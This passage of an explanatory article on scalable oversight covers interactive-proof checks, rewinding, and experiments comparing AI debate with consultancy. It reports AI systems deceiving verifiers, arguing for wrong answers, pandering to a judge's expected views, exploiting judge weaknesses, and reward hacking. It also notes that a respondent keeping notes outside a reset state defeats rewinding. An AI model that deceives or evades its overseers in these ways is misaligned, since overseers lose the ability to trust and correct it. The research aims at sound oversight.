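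The proof builds on a method for checking sums. A small version of the archiving job illustrates it. Four accounts are numbered by two digits, x and y, each 0 or 1. All have paid except the one with x = 0 and y = 1. The formula f(x, y) = 1 − y + xy gives 1 for each account that has paid and 0 for the other, so the true total is 3. The respondent claims it is 4. It must give each answer below as a straight line, meaning a fixed number plus a multiple of the variable.

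1. The user asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), the number of paying accounts for each x. The right answer is 1 + x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The respondent needs a total of 4, so it answers with the constant 2.
2. The user picks x at random from 0 to 100 and gets 7. The right value is now 8, but the respondent has committed itself to 2.
3. She asks for f(7, y). The right answer is 1 + 6y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The respondent needs them to add up to 2, so it answers with the constant 1.
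4. She picks y at random, gets 5, and works out f(7, 5) = 1 − 5 + 35 = 31. The respondent's answer gives 1, so its claim was false.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round the lie has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected. A million accounts would require 20 rounds and a wider range of random numbers, but the user would still calculate f only once.

The last step fails when a person asks questions in ordinary language. The user can calculate f(7, 5) only because she has a formula, and nobody has a formula for whether a payment counts under the policy. A person can judge a real account, but no account has the digits 7 and 5, so asking whether it has paid is meaningless. She could construct the formula from the records, but only after reading all of them.

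Computer scientists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Chen and colleagues explain that Shamir's result no longer holds in general when a computation uses an oracle, but the corresponding result for debate still holds. In the earlier dispute over 16 accounts, the debaters ended at account 12, whose real record the user could open.

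An opponent therefore searches for the mistake on the user's behalf. Without one, the user would have to pick records at random, and her first pick would have a 1 in 16 chance of being the right one.

### When random checks are enough

Random checks work better when a few wrong judgements could not change the result. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. A false result then requires more than a share ε of wrong answers, so the verifier can expect to find one after about 1/ε random checks. For example, the claim that most of the company's accounts are inactive is robust if the majority is large, but the claim that no account on the list belongs to a paying customer is not robust, because a single record can refute it.

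Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make such proofs more efficient by returning the respondent to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adjust an answer to the other questions. In an experiment where the oracle was a program that recognised handwritten digits, the verifier consulted it a median of about 76 times, while the largest computation used it 67 million times. However, running the whole computation was faster when it used the oracle fewer than about seven million times.

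Asking test questions in a copy of the conversation, as suggested earlier, works much the same way. The guarantee fails if the respondent can store notes outside the saved state, so any memory file needs to be reset too.

These protocols assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a person who makes mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

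q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed that the product of these probabilities is at most δ, the risk of error she is willing to take. She rejects it if any check fails.

In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser has a list of 100 requirements, such as no overlapping sessions for the same speaker, and draws one at random for each check. If only one requirement is violated, q is 0.99. With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, so reducing the risk to 5% takes 332 passed checks. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and the organiser would miss the conflict 1% of the time if the two attempts were independent. If an opponent points to the conflict, the organiser needs only one check.

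A long series of checks also makes true claims more likely to be rejected, because one mistake by the person can be enough. Zhang and colleagues guarantee that a true claim passes n checks with a probability of at least cⁿ if the AI system always answers adequately. For n = 332 and c = 0.9, this lower bound is practically zero. The guarantee is therefore stronger with a few checks that a person can do reliably. Zhang and colleagues have not yet measured how reliable people are, so the values of c in their examples are assumptions.

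### Debate and consultancy in 2024

Researchers have mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The AI systems could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and quotations. A program checked the quotations against the text. In consultancy, the AI system had to argue for the right answer in half of the cases and for the wrong one in the rest.

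| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The language models that served as judges became more accurate when the researchers made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made consultants more persuasive. A persuasive debater faces an equally persuasive opponent, whereas only the judge, who hasn't read the story, can respond to a consultant.

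Human judges who could comment or ask questions after each round of a debate were exactly as accurate as those who only read the finished debate, and questioning made language-model judges less accurate. In consultancy, however, further rounds of questioning made language-model judges more accurate, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer became less convincing as they went on.

Khan and colleagues also read all 161 cases in which a person had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not got the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A user who questions the archiving agent but can't see the payment records is in the same position as the judge of a consultancy, because she doesn't know what the agent has left out and so can hardly ask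 about it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models as the judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in every type of task. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering without help. Much of the benefit in the story experiment may therefore have come from the quotations, which gave the judges information they could not otherwise have had.

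### Why consultancy is not an examination

In consultancy, as in an examination, one party questions a single AI system. An agent under examination normally gives its own answer, but a consultant has to defend an assigned one, which is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this random assignment probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

The judge in a consultancy also wants to find the right answer, while an examiner wants to find out whether the agent understands. A consultant that misleads the judge about a story may understand it perfectly, and may even need to understand it to choose misleading quotations. An examiner who had the right answers would notice the false claims immediately. She could also ask about cases the agent had not prepared for, whereas the judge has to choose between two fixed answers.

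The open consultancy tested by Kenton and colleagues is closer to an examination, as the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. On the text questions without a hidden text, a judge that always agreed with the consultant would have been right 84% of the time and learned nothing from its questions.

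In open debate, where a second system argued against the first one's choice, the judges recognised wrong choices much more often but also rejected some right ones. For the archiving job this may be a good trade-off, since wrongly keeping an account open does less harm than locking out a paying customer.

Double consultancy, in which two consultants make their cases separately, is a fairer comparison with debate because the judge gets help from more than one system. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers who tried it in 2024 found it the strongest of the alternatives to debate that they tested.

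### Experiments since 2025

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the assigned sides. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. In the debates, a critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed compared with open consultancy.

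| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. In the three pairings where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before.

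Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and in preliminary tests neither did questions from the judge. The user could therefore ask a second agent for one written critique of the archiving list and check the accounts named in the critique. Short exchanges may also be easier to judge. When Sanayei and colleagues had models rank the arguments in a play about a jury, the best correlation with the calculated ranking was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments and 0.33 for one with 39.

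In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already had opinions judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views did worst with a consultant, falling from 63.4% to 55.9%. They often started with the right answer, so their accuracy had further to fall when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

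In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant saw only one exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while the fall from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy was not significant.

The size of the improvement is partly due to the low starting point. There were two possible answers, so judges who ignored the debate and guessed again would have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom were right at the end. If all 92 had guessed, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The study is good evidence that debate changed wrong opinions, but weaker evidence that the judges ended up better than chance.

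Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterward. If two colleagues are available to judge a dispute over the archiving list, the user should probably collect their verdicts separately.

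The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Judges that already answer most questions correctly have little to gain from a debate, and half of the debate supports the wrong side.

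All these experiments used debate to help a judge, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed it mainly for training AI systems. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that used it for training. In one, debate reduced reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. In the other, it made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

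### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater that argues for a false answer may believe it, in which case it isn't lying and the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't apply. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested what four models believed before they debated.

One study started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, put each to every model it tested five times, and recorded the most common answer. It then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its position, which left only 145. An examiner who asks a question in a single wording could easily mistake an answer that depends on that wording for a settled view.

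Before some of the debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with its recorded belief, then let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge seemed to favour. An agent may do the same with the user, so she should hear the agent's opinion of an account before revealing her own.

The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was instructed to stay objective. The models persuaded it more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared the arguments directly, it gave higher ratings to the ones that went against the models' beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. The researchers take the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. Another explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs, since language models learn from similar texts, and was easier to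 persuade of views it already held. The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the side the models believed was true.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage, perhaps because nobody could answer its last statement. A user reading a dispute between two agents can have them write each round's statements at the same time, so that neither sees the other's first.

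### Combining the two

An AI system could suggest questions to the human examiner. The closest test of this is a version of consultancy in Khan and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4 Turbo questioned the consultant and a person read the transcript and decided. Debate produced significantly more accurate verdicts. But GPT-4 Turbo did not have the story, so it was no better placed than the person to find what the consultant was hiding. For the archiving job, the agent suggesting questions should have the policy and the payment records. It could then suggest accounts on which likely misreadings of the policy would give different results, and the user could work out the right answers before asking.

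One model can also cross-examine another by itself, as Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 for detecting factual errors. In a newer study by Zhang and colleagues, one model answered a question and supported its answer with smaller claims, and another challenged the weakest point until it accepted or rejected the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the first answer unchanged.

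| Respondent and questioner | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |

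On the GPQA questions, acceptance by the questioner, Haiku, was a useful sign that an answer was right. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its acceptance was not a sign that an answer was right. It probably could not check the claims it was asking about. In another GPQA test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, and Haiku accepted 12 of 198. When Sonnet also had to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the questioner was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, but this difference could be due to chance.

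A third possibility is to examine each debater before the debate. The 2025 study of debaters' beliefs did something similar, but it used the results to select questions and did not test whether a judge who knows the results decides better. The main benefit would probably be finding misunderstandings that both debaters share. In the archiving job, the user could ask each agent separately about an account with automatic payments. If both would archive it, she knows that they will never argue about it, and she can correct the rule herself. That would fix the error for the 12 accounts with automatic payments. The second agent could then check the new list for the 8 misread dates.
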